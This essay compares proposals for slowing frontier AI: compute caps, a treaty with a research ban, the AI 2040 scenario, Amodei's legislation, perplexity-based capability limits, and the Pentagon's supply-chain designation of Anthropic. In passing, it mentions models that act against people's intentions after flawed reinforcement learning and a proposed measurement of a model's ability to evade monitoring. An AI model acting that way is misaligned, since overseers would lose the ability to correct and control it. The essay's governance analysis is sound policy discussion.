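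These controls depend on who is buying the chips, not on how carefully the buyer develops AI. They give Washington some leverage over Chinese labs but place no requirements on American ones. A government could trade access to chips for safety commitments, but a buyer has no reason to make them if it expects the ban to continue regardless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to keep the controls while the two countries cooperate on safety, and welcomes a new hotline between them for reporting incidents.

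### How a cap wears away

A cap on training compute gets weaker every year, because better algorithms let a lab do more with the same number of operations. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years the largest legal training run is worth

effective compute = cap × g^t

measured in the methods of the cap's first year. Suppose governments set the cap at 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth of the largest known run, and keep it there for three years.

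| Algorithms improve, per year | Growth in effective compute after three years | Largest legal run is then worth | Cap needed to cancel out the growth | Years until a legal run is worth 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 24 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 5.7 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^27 | 10^21 | 2.7 |

The last column shows how long the cap would keep new models below the level that a training run the size of Grok 4's could have reached on the day the cap began. The three rates are roughly Byrnes's count for the core learning algorithm, Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, and Anson Ho's 2026 guess, which includes post-training. Depending on the rate, the cap might keep models below that level for a generation or for less than three years.

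The median catch-up rate that Scher published for MIRI is higher still, at 16 times a year. At that rate, the compute allowed under the cap would be worth 4,096 times as much after three years. But the rate would probably fall under a worldwide cap. Followers catch up quickly partly by copying stronger models or training on their outputs, and a cap would stop anyone from legally training new, stronger models, though followers could still learn from existing ones.

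A regulator could keep lowering the cap to make up for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and every reduction would bring more companies, universities and eventually hobbyists under supervision.

### A cap and a ban on research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a cap on compute can't work alone. Their draft treaty would ban building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The US and China would lead the coalition that enforces it.

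The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and supervision for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal.

Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its peak speed, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the supervision threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips would need only 27 days to match a 10^24-operation run that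 used the original methods.

For this reason the treaty would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or that would help someone evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, because steady progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. By an estimate they cite, the Transformer equaled about two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention could come with little warning. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute than neural networks.

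Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would also check that legal training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. The ban would not cover work on specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

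The research ban would be much harder to enforce than the cap, because inspectors can count chips but can't stop researchers from thinking about algorithms or testing many ideas in runs too small to need approval. The line between general and specialised AI would also cause disputes. Scher and colleagues don't claim that a ban would stop all the prohibited research, but it wouldn't need to if it slowed progress enough for the cap to last.

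The treaty's proponents acknowledge that governments lack the political will for it and that authoritarians might abuse it. They answer that without it, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. A pause by one country would not be enough. They estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Their plan has probably become harder to carry out since they published it. They argued that governments should act before AI can substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. By late 2026 agents were doing a large part of the research at leading labs, so restricting only new training would leave those labs with much of the labour they need to improve their algorithms.

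### Growing compute while slowing algorithms

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes nearly the opposite in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

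According to Forethought, the largest training runs in the plan grow from 10^26 operations now to 10^32 in 2035, while governments slow algorithmic progress. That is about 4.6-fold growth a year over nine years, close to the recent trend of fivefold. So most of the slowdown would have to come from algorithms, or from rules about what labs may do with their chips. Chipmakers and cloud companies would have less reason to oppose this plan than a cap on compute, because their customers would keep buying.

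Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. The blog's author, who contributed some of the plan's writing, argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that regulators could leave ordinary computers alone. H100 chips cost about $40,000 each, so they aren't used in laptops, and the largest successful training run across scattered computers has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Whether that is reassuring depends on where the limit is. If frontier scale means a run the size of Grok 4's, 0.1 percent is 5 × 10^23 operations, which is far smaller than the runs in AI 2040 but half of what the treaty would allow.

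Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it aims for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. He put the odds of governments adopting it at 5 to 20 percent.

One critic in an online discussion of *AI 2040* thought it largely ignored the chance that a small lab might discover an approach that doesn't need massive compute. Another participant replied that the plan makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, but conceded that it leaves out the restrictions they consider most effective. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more basic objection that the plan details how the US and China would make all use of compute visible to governments, but has no procedure for deciding what to do with that information. Two governments could agree on how many chips each has and still have no way to settle whether a particular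 training run is too dangerous.

### What scale dependence means for both plans

Forethought argues that scale-dependent algorithmic improvements make a compute cap more effective than people assume, and make it harder to slow algorithmic progress while compute grows. It uses estimates from a version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, in which algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, measured at the amounts of compute labs used. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, algorithms would have become only 155 times as efficient.

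That lengthens the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Under a cap, three years of progress at the slower rate would let each operation accomplish about 7 times as much, compared with 27 times in the threefold case. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers. If so, governments that cap compute would have less need to ban research.

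In AI 2040, by contrast, training runs keep growing, which makes scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to notice. Delaying a discovery could also make its eventual effect larger. Forethought gives the example of a method that would triple efficiency if discovered today but might improve it a hundredfold if discovered when training runs are much bigger. A government that held back such a method for five years could face a sudden jump in efficiency when someone found it.

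A cap might slow algorithmic progress less than this argument suggests. Forethought's figures describe pre-training, and nobody has measured how far the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale. Progress at a fixed, modest scale has also been faster than the argument implies. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated for matching GPT-2, three years would bring a gain of about 16 times, though partly from better use of the chips. A cap would also push researchers towards methods that work well in small runs.

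A limit on the size of each run doesn't limit a lab's total compute either. A lab with enough chips for one run the size of Grok 4's could instead do 500 legal runs of 10^24 operations and have AI agents plan and interpret them. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, another report from Forethought, argues that AI systems that can fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better systems within months, even without more computing power.

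Whitfill and colleagues' model suggests the opposite. In it, algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so the time horizon of AI agents grows in proportion to compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would double the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. But the model assumes that software can't improve itself without more compute, so it can't be used to test whether software could.

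Forethought's argument is a stronger objection to AI 2040 than to the treaty's research ban. If labs get larger and larger training runs, they can do more experiments and gain more from what they find, so governments would have to suppress research very effectively. Under a cap, steady progress may well be slow, but one major method that works at small scale would be enough to undo the protection, and a research ban is partly insurance against that.

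### Limiting capability itself

In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that don't depend on counting operations. In an essay, Amodei suggests legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in labs, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and rules on the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

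Anthropic has taken some smaller steps on its own. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is much less than Amodei wants the law to require. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, so voluntary waits will tend to be short.

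On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman said the limits could rise as human abilities improve and people gain confidence in safety measures. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on the limits under the proposal and need safeguards in place before each increase.

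Such limits need a yardstick. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which is easy to calculate from the loss L:

perplexity = e^L

In Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means that the model's prediction of the next word is on average as uncertain as an even choice among 7.4 words. If the loss falls to 1.9, perplexity falls to 6.7.

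One big advantage of a limit on perplexity over a compute cap is that better pre-training methods don't weaken it. A lab that finds a better method can reach the limit with fewer operations, which makes its model cheaper to train, but the limit is as strict as before.

Perplexity's drawback is that it leaves out everything a lab does after pre-training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on Kaplan's December reply, gives the figures Kaplan used.

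| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Kaplan also argued that labs could easily game the measure by changing training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pre-training alone would also encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

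*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. If Ivanov's results from open-weight models apply to the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect might be smaller, because labs would shift their effort to whatever the cap left out.

Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game than any single measure. But regulators can count chips without relying on anyone's opinion, while capability test results depend on the choice of questions, and estimates of the research speedup depend partly on researchers' opinions.

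### Whom each proposal would empower

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who would check | Who would gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a cap and research ban | Large training runs and some research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | The US and Chinese governments |
| AI 2040 | Pace of algorithmic progress | Governments, with wide access to information | Governments |
| Amodei's legislation | Risky training and fast self-improvement | Regulators and embedded evaluators | Regulators and evaluators |
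| OpenAI's capability limits | Capability relative to people | The labs, unless outsiders get access | Lab executives and safety staff |

The treaty would give the two governments a veto over frontier training. Capability researchers would lose most of their bargaining power, since no lab could legally hire them for their main skill. Researchers would still matter as witnesses, because a covert project would be hard to hide from the people working on it.

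Amodei's proposal would legally require labs to allow outside evaluation, which they can now stop allowing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposal as Amodei asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and says his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The fixed costs would weigh less on Anthropic than on a new lab, and companies do sometimes support regulation that burdens their rivals more. But a power to block risky training would apply to Anthropic's models too, and Anthropic's possible benefit doesn't show that the rules are bad.

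Altman and Brockman's approach would leave the most power with the labs. Only a lab can measure the perplexity of a model it hasn't released, and it has a commercial reason to keep the figure private. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki saying that publishing its measurements gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. If labs had to show good safeguards before passing a limit, their safety researchers would gain leverage, because the next model would depend on the researchers' work. How much leverage they gained would depend on whether someone outside the lab could reject the lab's evidence.

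Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate compute. It promises that independent evaluators will monitor these figures. This could give regulators and the public information that compute holders and investors still lack. However, access is useful only if evaluators can complete their work, and METR never got to finish its check of Anthropic's compute allocation.

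Legislation became more likely after the midterm elections. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, could pass an AI bill, though the White House might not welcome it.

### State power that doesn't depend on chips

The US government has already put heavy pressure on a frontier lab without restricting its compute. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Such a designation works through procurement, keeping a company's products out of the government's supply chain.

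Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government made two parallel designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

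The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This reasoning could discourage safeguards elsewhere, because a lab needs some control over its models to stop customers from misusing them. A military buyer can reasonably worry that a supplier might change or restrict a system the military relies on. But if that worry justifies a designation, any lab that wants government work has a reason to give up control over how the government uses its models.

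The government could replace Anthropic with OpenAI, which signed its own contract, so it lost relatively little by refusing Anthropic's terms. But its leverage over Anthropic was limited, because Anthropic had many other customers and Google and Amazon kept investing in it. The government could punish Anthropic but had not made it drop the case by mid-November. A lab that depended mainly on government contracts would have found it much harder to refuse the government.

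The dispute also shows that a government with power over a lab won't necessarily use it to make AI safer. Here the lab wanted limits on dangerous uses and the government wanted them removed. If large training runs required licences, officials in the same government could delay a lab's next model during such a dispute, whatever reason they gave. A licensing law could reduce the risk of abuse by listing the grounds for refusing a training run and letting labs appeal to a court. One reader of the AI 2040 announcement thought the scenario should have considered the simpler possibility that the government would take over the AI companies, perhaps under the Defense Production Act.
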